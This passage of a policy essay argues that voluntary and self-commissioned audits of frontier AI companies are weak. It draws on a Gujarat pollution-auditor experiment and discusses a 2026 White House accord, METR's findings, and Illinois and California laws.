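The best evidence on outside checks comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The regulator could already punish polluters, though, so honest readings had consequences.

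Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who could measure almost anything inside the companies. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, attributed most of the acceleration to AI tools that help the company's researchers, and found no clear bottleneck that might slow it, according to NPR.

The public therefore learned of a worrying result, which is the main advantage of the arrangement. But no rule required Anthropic to act on the result. METR and Redwood published their findings about OpenAI without verifying the company's fixes. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so a very critical one might worry that it won't be invited back.

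The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* explains that companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether a model could hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor assesses them. The reports go to a committee of independent directors, which must make sure the company deals with any problems.

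As Open Magazine describes them, none of the layers specifies a result that would stop a launch or requires the findings to be published. The accord is voluntary, although the administration is considering making it law. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their accounts, the auditor has the same motive to please the client as the auditors in Gujarat had. The directors' independence also varies. Musk has enough votes to replace any director at SpaceX, and Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta, so either might replace the members of a committee that blocked a launch he wanted.

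Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. This removes a weakness of the accord, because a company can't legally skip an audit in a year when it expects a bad report. How much the audits achieve will depend largely on the standard auditors apply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them write their own. An auditor who checked only compliance with such a framework would have to pass a company that released a dangerous model if the framework allowed the release.

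California's law doesn't require audits, and its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. With fines that small, an audit would have to influence a company mainly by embarrassing it, which would happen only if the public or the company's customers saw the result.

A yearly audit is also slow for this industry. It could check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but at the company's current pace of Opus releases, customers would already have been using most of the models for months.
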